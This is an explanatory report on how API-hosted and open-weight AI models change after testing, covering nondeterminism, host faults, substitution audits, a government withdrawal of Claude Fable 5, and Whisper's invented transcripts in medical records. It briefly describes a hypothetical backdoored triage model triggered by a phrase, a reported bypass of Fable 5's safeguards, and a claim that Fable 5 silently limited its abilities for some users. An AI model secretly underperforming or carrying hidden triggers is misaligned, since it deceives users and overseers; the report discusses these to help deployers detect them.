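A local test describes a model as it was on the day of the test. A clinic that calls the model through an API, rather than running a downloaded copy, depends on the host (the company that runs the model on its servers) to keep providing what the clinic tested. The host may be the developer, a cloud provider working with the developer or, for an open-weight model, any company with enough hardware.

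### Five kinds of change

Customers can run into the following changes:

- The developer releases a new version. Customers may have to choose it, or a general model name may start pointing to it automatically.
- The developer retires an old version, after which requests for it fail.
- The host changes how it serves the same version. It might compress the weights, storing each number with fewer digits to save memory. It might edit the default instructions that precede every message, or alter the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words.
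- The host introduces a fault by accident.
- The host answers some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one.

Developers normally announce new versions and retirements, but sometimes with little notice. In March 2023 OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would end API access to Codex, a code-writing model that researchers had used in published studies.

Hosts have less reason to announce changes to how they serve a model, but these changes can still affect decisions. *Position is Power* tested six commercial models with information about a person's demographic group placed either in the hidden instructions or in the user's message. When it was in the hidden instructions, all six described the groups in a more biased way, and some changed how they ranked groups for scarce resources. The experiment did not track any host's instructions over time, but it suggests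 that a host could affect who gets priority by moving this information, without its customers seeing the move.

### Different answers to the same request

A different answer to the same question doesn't necessarily mean that any of these changes has happened. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how the model chooses among them. At higher temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same message should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

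The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

The same model can give different answers to the same message. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to the way hosts process many customers' requests together in batches, whereas engineers often blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The host's software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. A patient's message might therefore get one answer on a busy Monday morning and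 another on Sunday night.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City, and the answers diverged further after that. When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. An API customer can't install it, so the host would have to decide that consistency was worth the delay.

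If a triage tool answers only "urgent" or "routine", rounding can change the label only when the two are almost equally probable, so it mostly affects borderline patients. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one different word near the start could lead to a different conclusion. Either way, a clinic has to compare many answers before it can say the model has changed.

### Early measurements

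Commercial APIs were already changing without notice before language models were common. Researchers at A2I2, an applied AI institute at Deakin University in Australia, sent the same pictures to image-recognition APIs four months apart. The labels and confidence scores had changed, and the documentation did not mention it. In *How Did the Model Change?* (2022), Lingjiao Chen and three colleagues compared the results of commercial APIs in 2020 and 2021 on the same data. Performance had changed significantly in 12 of 36 cases, sometimes for the worse.

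*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 98% to 2%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the prime-number test was prime. The March version usually answered that a number was prime and the June version usually answered that it wasn't, so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a large loss of ability. Chen and his co-authors then added an equal number of composite numbers. Accuracy still fell, but less sharply, from 84% to 51%, which is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which made programs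 fail the automatic test even if the code was correct.

This criticism matters most to people who want to know whether GPT-4 became less capable. For a deployer, a change in the model's behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of capability. If a clinic's software expects the single word "urgent" and the model starts adding formatting marks, the software may fail to recognise the label.

However, the study compared two versions that OpenAI offered separately through its API. A customer who requested the March version by name would have continued to receive it for the time being. The results show how much consecutive versions can differ, but they aren't evidence that a single version changed without notice.

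### Faults under an unchanged name

Some of the most detailed evidence of changes within one version comes from a developer's accounts of its own mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From August 5, the company mistakenly sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer documents, and these servers gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on August 29 sent more requests to these servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16%. Once a customer's request had gone to one of them, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some customers were affected much more than others.

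Two more faults appeared in late August. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question in English might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. New code also exposed an error in the software that translates programs into instructions for Google's chips, which sometimes made the servers discard the most likely token. The same message could get a good answer on one request and a bad one on the next.

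In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison recalled Anthropic's assurances that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But a botched upgrade to the serving software still degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, even though customers were requesting the same version by name.

Users began to report problems in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell these reports from ordinary complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had found the causes.

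A clinic could easily have missed the first fault as well. If it had sent 100 test messages in mid-August, when each had a 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, the chance that all of them reached a right one would have been 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 45%. The rate also depended on the host. The misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud, and it affected fewer than one in 200,000 requests on Google's.

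An organisation that buys a finished product is also exposed to the vendor's own changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes in spring 2026 that affected its programming tool and some related products but not its API:

- On March 4, the company reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster, and told users so. It reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints.
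- From March 26 to April 10, a bug in a cost-saving feature kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then included one on which scores fell by 3%. The company removed the instruction on April 20.

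One company chose to publish these accounts, so they can't show how often such faults occur or whether its competitors have fewer. But they are relevant to who should be responsible. Only Anthropic could see where its servers were sending requests, but its customers noticed the bad answers before its tests detected them. A deployer could have reported the fault only if it checked its results, and even then it could not have corrected it.

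### Checking for a cheaper model

A host can also change the model deliberately. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that large models cost much more to run than small ones, so a host can save money by quietly using a small or compressed model for some requests.

Asking a model what it is is a poor way to check whether it has changed. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models' answers were usually right about their family and developer, but right about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A host can also add an instruction that makes another company's model identify itself as Meta's Llama. Software that recognises models by their writing style was no better than chance at telling full models from compressed ones. Well-known test questions are unreliable too, since a dishonest host can recognise them and send only those to the genuine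 model.

Better tests compare the API's answers with those of a copy the customer knows is genuine. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the API for one answer to each question and the genuine copy for many. They score every answer by how predictable its words are, then rank the API's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If too many of the API's answers land near the top or bottom, the models probably differ. The questions can be ordinary ones, so the host is unlikely to notice the test.

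Statistical testing is difficult because an honest host's outputs can also differ from those of the genuine copy. Zhu and colleagues assume that the API and the genuine copy use the same settings, but a host may choose its own temperature, discourage repeated words or add default instructions, often without documenting this. A test that treats one configuration as correct will flag honest hosts as dishonest, but allowing for every reasonable configuration may cause it to miss dishonest ones.

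### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing partial substitution of a model from the effects of an honest host's settings by how the answers change. An honest host's settings tend to shift all of its answers a little, whereas partial substitution makes a few answers very unusual.

The auditor sends the API a set of ordinary questions, for example 200, and runs each answer through its own copy of the claimed model. The copy gives a probability *q* for each token in the answer, and the token's surprisal is −log *q*, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The score for the whole answer is

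*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

where *s* is a token's surprisal, *H* is the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, σ² is the variance, and the sums run over all the tokens in the answer. A typical answer scores close to zero. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model had two options, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. An answer with three of the unlikely tokens would score exactly zero, and one with ten of them would score 4.3.

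Next, the auditor adjusts for the host's temperature setting by recalculating the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeping the temperature at which the scores add up to almost zero. If an honest host runs the model at an unexpectedly high temperature, this step brings the scores for its answers back to normal. Answers from another model should still stand out, because no single temperature makes their wording typical of the claimed model.

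Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a limit. To set the limit, it generates answers with its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with changes such as different temperatures, repetition penalties, default instructions and compressed weights. For each configuration, it finds the count that an honest host would exceed in 5% of audits, and it uses the largest of these counts as the limit. In one set of tests the limit was seven, so a host failed if eight or more of its 200 answers scored above 3.

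Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 services that appeared to be serving one of two open-weight models honestly. In simulated audits, it wrongly flagged 23 of them less than 1% of the time, but the service with the highest false-alarm rate was flagged 6.9% of the time. A clinic that used that service and audited it every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.931¹²), so it should repeat the test before accusing the provider.

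Mei and colleagues imitated dishonest hosts by mixing other models' answers with genuine ones. With 200 questions and 10% of the answers substituted, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The results below are for hosts that claim to serve the model Qwen3.8-27B. The short answers had at most 30 tokens, and the long ones had up to 400 and used the host's default settings.

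| Substitute for 10% of answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the claimed model. In the setting where the method detected nothing at 10%, it caught at most 7% of cases when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. A host would save little by using the old release, since it has as many parameters as the new one, but a careless host might fail to upgrade.

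An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank test by Zhu and colleagues to allow for the same range of honest settings. On short answers, the adapted test detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried.

A host can fail an audit without cheating. One service that openly adds its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A host can also pass without serving the full model, because some compression counts as legitimate under the method. Three services with heavily compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B passed almost every time. Only a test on a clinic's own task can show whether compression harms its patients.

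The most important limit is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights. A customer can check whether a company is serving the open-weight model it advertises, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic is serving the closed model it advertises. If two clouds offer the same closed model, the customer can compare them, but a difference would not show which one is genuine. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model it is running. Such hardware could work for closed models, but only if the host agrees to install it.

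### Losing access altogether

On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

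The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, though customers of the big cloud providers waited longer.

Little has been documented about how this affected customers. The website The State of AI describes active sessions that failed and new requests that went to a weaker model. CXM (2026), a trade publication, quotes the British MP Alistair Carns, who wrote that "British hospitals were piloting it". Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been on general release for only three days and the hospital use Carns mentions was a pilot. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year could do much more damage.

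Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. So a bank that had tested Fable 5 on its own software on June 10 would have had to test it again in July.

Some of these changes may come without notice. According to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government*, Fable 5 limited its abilities without notifying users when they used it to develop advanced language models, and Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. FoxxeLabs is a minor technology site, so this claim needs confirmation from a stronger source.

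Governments may interrupt access again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly completed its framework for advanced models in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). Conner notes that this leaves it unclear which models the framework covers. A hospital therefore can't look up whether the model it uses is one of them.

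### Pinning, regression tests and fallbacks

Deployers can take three main precautions. Version pinning fixes a system to one named version of a model. A regression test is a set of cases with known answers that the deployer runs repeatedly to detect changes. A fallback is another model, or a manual procedure, that takes over when the main model fails or disappears.

| Change | Version pinning | Regression test | Fallback |
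|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Prevents a surprise switch | Shows the effect before switching | Rarely needed |
| Retirement | Delays the switch at most | Helps to compare replacements | Covers a gap |
| Change to serving | No protection | Detects large effects | Useful if the host won't reverse it |
| Fault | No protection | May miss occasional errors | Useful once someone notices |
| Substitution | No protection | Works if the host doesn't recognise it | Useful while changing hosts |
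| Forced withdrawal | No protection | No protection | The main protection |

A clinic that pins an old version also keeps that version's known mistakes, including any that the developer has since corrected. When the developer retires the version, the clinic may have to move up several versions at once and repeat its local validation against a deadline.

The example clinic could build a regression test from 1,000 past messages that a doctor has already labelled. It would first run them through the model several times in quick succession to measure how much the labels vary when the model hasn't changed. Suppose that about 10 labels differ between any two runs. If the model stays the same, a later run will differ from the first on 20 or more labels only about once in 300 tests, so the clinic could treat 20 differences as an alarm. A change that affects the labels of 3% of messages would raise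 the number of differences to about 40, and the next test would detect it.

An occasional fault is much harder to find. If 0.8% of requests go wrong and a third of those get the wrong label, the fault adds only two or three differences to the usual 10, so the clinic would usually miss it. It would help to check the direction of the differences as well as their number, since 10 labels that all change from urgent to routine are more worrying than 10 that change both ways. The clinic should also replace some of the messages regularly, so that the host can't learn to recognise them and the test reflects what patients currently write.

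Software can do much of this work. The Deakin researchers built a layer that sits between an application and an API, routinely checks for changes, and keeps altered labels or confidence scores from reaching users. A person still has to decide what to do when the layer finds a change.

After the June withdrawal, law firms began to recommend fallbacks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advises companies to review how far they have built such models into their tools and to plan for continuity. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so Anthropic's customers could switch to it, but only those who had tested it on their own cases knew how well it would perform on them. A fallback needs its own local validation and alert threshold. Ideally, it should come from a different developer and run on a different host, because one company's outage could otherwise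 disable both models.

A clinic could also have its nurses read the messages, if it has enough of them. Reading 1,000 messages at one minute each takes almost 17 hours. A clinic that reduced its staff after introducing the tool may no longer be able to manage without it.

### Measuring how often pinned models change

Published evidence doesn't yet show how often a pinned model changes enough to harm anyone. Developers' accounts cover only the faults they found and chose to report, and outsiders can't run substitution tests that need the weights on closed models.

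Researchers could measure this by sending tasks to pinned versions of the main models every day for a year, through several hosts. The tasks should come from real uses, such as triage messages and loan applications, and have known answers, so that researchers can tell harmless changes in wording from changes in error rates. Mixing new tasks in with the old would make the test harder to recognise. The researchers would also run the tasks on their own copies of the open-weight models to see how much of the variation came from the host. At the end of the year, developers and hosts would hand over their records of every change to their serving software, and the researchers would compare these with the shifts they had found.

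If the error rates stayed within the range seen in an unchanged copy, a deployer could validate a pinned version thoroughly once and then run small regular checks. If the rates often changed without an announcement, a validation result might be out of date within weeks. Deployers would then need to test continuously and insist on contracts requiring notice of changes to how the model is served, as well as to its version.

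## What users can check before relying on a model, and whether open weights help

A contract can require a host to announce changes to a model, but the checks a customer can run itself depend on how much of the model it can access. A clinic may have only the developer's description, or it may have the weights and even the training data.

### Five levels of access

In the table below, each level includes everything in the rows above it.

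| The clinic has | It can find out | It still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What the developer tested and reported | How often the model mislabels the clinic's own messages |
| Queries | Its error rate on those messages | How close each label was to being different |
| Probabilities | Which labels were borderline | What happens inside the model when it makes a mistake |
| Weights | Which internal signals accompany a mistake, and whether changing them helps | For certain, whether published test cases were in the training data |
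| Training data | Whether they were, and which kinds of patient are missing | How the model will handle new kinds of message, unless it tests them |

Users can validate a model locally just by querying it, but the results are more useful if the model also returns probabilities. Suppose a triage tool labels two messages "routine", one with a probability of 99% and the other with 51%. A clinic that sees only the labels can't tell these cases apart. If it also sees the probabilities, and has checked on past cases that lower ones go with more mistakes, it could send every message below 80% to a nurse.

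Even with the weights, a clinic can't be sure whether the questions in a published test were in the model's training data. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 exam questions correctly, including all 300 that were in its training data. It got 600 of the other 700 right, so its score on unfamiliar questions is 86%, not 90%. Someone with the training data could search it for the questions, but someone with only the weights or probabilities has to look for indirect signs. For example, if the model assigns a much higher probability to a question's exact wording than to a reworded version, the question was probably in the training data. The absence of such signs proves little, because the model may have been trained on a paraphrase. The clinic can mostly avoid the problem by testing the model on its own unpublished messages.

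Training data can also be too large to examine closely. OpenAI trained a recent version of Whisper, its open-weight model for turning speech into text, on more than five million hours of audio. One person would need over 570 years to listen to it all without a break. The five-million-hour figure comes from OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* page on Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

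### What developers document

A model card describes a model's purpose, training, test results and known limits. The card for one version of Whisper has only "No information provided" under "Training Data". Hugging Face staff wrote part of the card's text and copied part from an older card. Users downloaded this version 7.8 million times in one month.

The card is more helpful about the model's faults. OpenAI warns that Whisper may write words nobody spoke, and that its accuracy varies with language and accent. It strongly recommends testing the model in the setting where people will use it, and recommends against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". A doctor may later prescribe a drug based on a transcript, even though a vendor might argue that the transcript itself isn't a decision.

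Warnings and terms can change when another company redistributes a model. On its *openai-whisper-large* page, Microsoft advises using Whisper "with caution in high-risk domains", which a hospital could read as permission. Whisper's own licences are permissive, but NVIDIA offers an optimised copy under its own licence, with a notice that anyone who downloads a model assumes the risk of harm from its outputs.

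In *PeaTMOSS*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2024) looked for licence conflicts on a larger scale. In mid-2023 they collected records of 281,638 pre-trained models, nearly all from Hugging Face, and traced 15,129 software projects to the 2,530 models those projects used. The model's licence conflicted with the project's in 0.24% of cases. This figure covers only open-source projects and only legal compatibility, and a project that complies with a model's licence may still omit the warnings on the model's card.

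Large developers also leave a lot undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its main sources of data. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

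The average had been 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used in training, but it did not do so in 2025, although it was still among the three highest scorers.

Companies that release weights vary in how open they are about everything else. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose main models are open, averaged 81. The other three companies with open main models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average of about 35 for the eight companies whose main models are not open. Even when a company scores high, a clinic may not find what it needs. Nine indicators cover topics such as hardware and energy use, and a company could satisfy all nine without publishing how often its model misreads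 "no chest pain".

### Explanations assembled from suppliers' explanations

Employers and banks sometimes have to explain a decision to the person it affects. Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens when a company must base its explanation on what its suppliers pass on. In their simulated hiring tool, each model receives an applicant's details and the outputs of its suppliers' models, and the last model in the chain produces the hiring score.

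They used a common kind of explanation that estimates how much a small change in each input would change the output for one applicant. A program produces it by slightly altering the inputs many times, recording the outputs and fitting a straight line to them. A company that can't run its supplier's model this way has to multiply the supplier's estimate by its own.

Suppose an extra year of experience raises a supplier's "seniority" score by 0.5, and each point of seniority raises the employer's hiring score by 4. The extra year then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 points to the hiring score. If the supplier overestimates its figure by 20%, as 0.6, and the employer overestimates its own by 25%, as 5, the employer will tell the applicant that the year is worth 3 points, which is 50% too high.

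Hopkins and colleagues proved that, in a chain of *d* models, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

*C*ᵈ⁻¹*e* + *K*(1 + *C* + *C*² + … + *C*ᵈ⁻²)

where *e* is the error in the explanation at the start of the chain, and *C* and *K* depend on the models and on how noisy each company's estimate is. If *e* is 1, *C* is 2 and *K* is 0.5, the limit is 2.5 for two models and 11.5 for four. The limit grows exponentially only if *C* is greater than 1.

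They also tested chains of small neural networks on invented applicants with 12 characteristics each. In each of 50 trials, they compared two explanations for 100 applicants, one built up along the chain and one calculated with access to the whole system. The two agreed less as the chain grew longer and as each model had more suppliers. An applicant who followed the chained explanation generally had to change more to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

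The experiment used simple networks and invented data, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real hiring system. An employer could also avoid the problem by sending altered applications through the entire chain. Each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which Hopkins and colleagues expect would multiply API costs by a hundred or more. If the suppliers' models were open-weight, the employer could run the queries on its own machines and pay only for the computing.

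### The risks of a downloaded model

A downloaded model file can itself be dangerous. Some formats store the model as a Python object, and loading the object runs any code hidden in it, which an attacker could use to copy patients' records. Safer formats hold only numbers, and OpenAI's sample code for Whisper requests one.

Someone can tamper with a model's weights. An attacker might train a triage model to behave normally unless a message contains a certain phrase, and then to answer "routine". A clinic's test on 1,000 ordinary messages would be very unlikely to include the phrase. If the clinic has the weights file, it can compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the developer calculated the code, but not that the developer's original was sound. A model behind an API could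 have the same hidden behaviour, and its customers would have no file to check.

Other flaws arise without any attacker. A developer may train a new model on an older model's outputs, which is cheaper than paying people to label data. Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that this passes on Whisper's tendency to invent text. Developers who train on Whisper's transcripts usually filter out the invented ones first, so the new model's training data has no examples where the correct output for silence is no text.

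The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test the models trained this way. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that one of them, Distil-Whisper, invents less text in long recordings than Whisper does, which is evidence against the argument.

Hopkins and colleagues found that a model that met a fairness requirement could stop meeting it after fine-tuning, and that restoring fairness meant doing worse on other goals. A deployer therefore can't assume that the results on the original model's card apply to a fine-tuned copy.

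If a downloaded model has a fault, its licence may not require anyone to fix it, and any fix helps only the deployers who install it.

### Whisper in medical records

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. Two years later, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool based on it, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Nabla, the vendor, had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language. The tool used the model to transcribe consultations, then summarised them for the doctor's notes.

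*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi, Schellmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence of Whisper's faults. The study used recorded interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to differ from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked those clips by hand.

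Whisper invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, since the method used to detect inventions would miss a clip if Whisper invented the same text twice. About 38% of the faulty transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false relationship. In one, the speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the other speakers. Inventions were more common in clips with longer pauses.

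The 1.4% rate is for clips that averaged only 10 seconds. If each 10-second stretch of a 15-minute consultation independently had the same 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.986⁹⁰, or about 72%. The length of the recordings may be why a researcher quoted by Burke and Schellmann found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

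In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 clips to OpenAI's Whisper service again, and only 12 still produced invented text. Most of this improvement can't be due to chance, because 312 of the 374 transcripts made from these clips in the spring had contained inventions, so most of the clips should have failed again if nothing had changed. The researchers credit an update in late November. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced no invented text on the same clips. That comparison favours those services because the researchers had chosen the clips for Whisper's failures and might have missed clips on which only another service failed.

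The downloadable models still have the problem. In September 2026 Zolkepli reported that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 26 of 42 clips of quiet background noise and for 97% of 600 music clips. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.4%, since nobody speaks in the clips. Zolkepli also ran the model without a common safeguard that retries suspicious transcripts with different settings. But a deployer could also run Whisper without safeguards, because vLLM, a program for running models, omits several of them.

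A deployer can also miss the fault by testing on the wrong recordings. Zolkepli searched existing audio collections for clips that produced obvious inventions or long repetitions. About 55% of clips did so in a collection of noisy YouTube audio, compared with 0.4% in a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to include only speech. A hospital that tested Whisper on neatly trimmed sentences could conclude that it rarely invents text.

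Because Whisper's weights are public, outsiders have been able to modify the model to reduce invented text, which they could not have done through an API that returns only text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found signals inside Whisper that distinguish audio likely to result in invented text. By adjusting those signals as the model ran, they cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 87% to 27% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a cut of over 80% without a loss of accuracy.

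Some repairs cause new faults. Zolkepli compared Whisper large-v3 with a version that a Malaysian company had fine-tuned partly on non-speech audio, and with his own best repaired version. He tested whether each model produced no text for background noise, and whether it could transcribe phrases that Whisper often inserts by mistake, such as "thank you for watching", when a synthetic voice spoke them.

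| | Whisper large-v3 | Malaysian version | Zolkepli's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over background noise | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Transcribed the spoken phrase | 69.8% | 41.1% | 82.7% |

The Malaysian version had learned to write less in general, and it produced no text for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli's repair did better because he trained it on the same phrases both as invented text to suppress and as real speech to transcribe. A hospital that chose a repair only by how rarely it invented text could end up with a model that leaves out what patients say.

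Nabla (2024) said, in response to the press coverage, that it had spent three years and $5 million collecting and labelling 7,000 hours of medical audio to train its own version of Whisper. Its software splits each note into separate facts and keeps only those that a language model can confirm from the transcript and the patient's context. This should catch mistakes in the summary, but it may miss a drug that Whisper invented, because the drug will also be in the transcript.

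The recording could show whether text was invented, but Nabla erased it by default. The company said that storing every consultation would create worse privacy problems, and it let clinicians keep the audio with the patient's consent. It also said that, in nine million consultations, "hallucination has never been reported as a significant issue". That claim depends on busy clinicians noticing and reporting invented text, usually with no recording to check.

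Similar products still make mistakes. An audit in Ontario reviewed tests of 20 approved AI scribes, which write notes from consultations. The tests used two simulated visits, and all 20 scribes had some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The consultant Will Falk objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests covered products from 2024 and that newer ones are better, though he thought the newer ones probably still invent things.

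In England, where 27 scribes are in use, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England described newer cases in August 2026. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one patient was told of nerve damage because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had never mentioned. These reports concern finished products, so they can't show whether the speech model or the summarising software was at fault. A hospital that bought the product might not be able to find out either.

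### Open weights or a hosted API

The case for open weights is that they let anyone inspect a model, keep a fixed version of it and process data in-house. Outsiders have inspected Whisper this way, locating a fault inside the model and testing several repairs. But Koenecke and colleagues discovered Whisper's invented text by sending audio clips to an API, so people can find serious faults without the weights.

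Privacy can matter to patients as well as hospitals. Burke and Schellmann describe a California legislator who refused to let her child's doctor share audio of a visit with outside technology companies. A hospital that ran Whisper on its own computers would not need to ask for this permission, because it could transcribe the visit without sending the audio to another company.

These benefits go to whoever holds the weights. Nabla, the vendor, held Whisper's weights, so it could inspect the model, retrain it and decide when to change it. Its customers had bought a finished product, and their audio still went to another company. Most of them would gain from Whisper's openness only if Nabla shared what it learned, or if outside researchers tested both Nabla's version and OpenAI's.

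Supporters of hosted APIs point out that a developer can correct a fault for all its customers at once. After the 2023 update, the hosted version of Whisper stopped inventing text on most of the clips where it had done so before, and customers did not have to install anything. A host can also enforce its usage policy. OpenAI concedes on Whisper's model card that, with a downloadable model, "it is impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses".

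An API customer also has a contract with an identifiable company, whereas a clinic that downloads a model may have nobody to complain to. Some laws exempt open-source models from duties that apply to other models. But a contract protects the customer less if the host disclaims responsibility in it, and the host's quick updates can introduce faults as well as correct them.

The choice between a hosted model and open weights depends partly on how quickly faults are corrected in each case. Suppose a fault puts invented text into 1% of notes at a hospital with 500 consultations a day, or five notes a day. If the host takes 38 days to correct it, as long as Anthropic took to find the causes of its 2025 faults, the hospital will have 190 bad notes. A hospital that runs its own copy and installs a repair after 10 days will have 50, but one that never learns of the repair will have 1,825 after a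 year.

Researchers could measure this with a model that is available both through an API and as open weights, such as Whisper. They would follow a few hundred hospitals, law firms and call centres for two years, some using the API and others running their own copies. Whenever someone published a new fault, the researchers would test the system each organisation was using every week until it passed. They would also count the faults introduced by the host's own changes, which a fixed copy would have avoided. If small organisations with their own copies installed repairs about as quickly as the host did, open weights would be the safer choice for most deployers. If only organisations with specialist staff did so, a small clinic would probably be better off with an API, as long as it kept testing the results.

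## Whether human review catches a model's mistakes

Organisations usually rely on a person to check a model's output, whether they run their own copy of the model or use one through an API. OpenAI and Anthropic both require human review of high-stakes decisions, the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, and hospitals generally leave the final decision to a clinician. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, points out that relying on human review assumes people check AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

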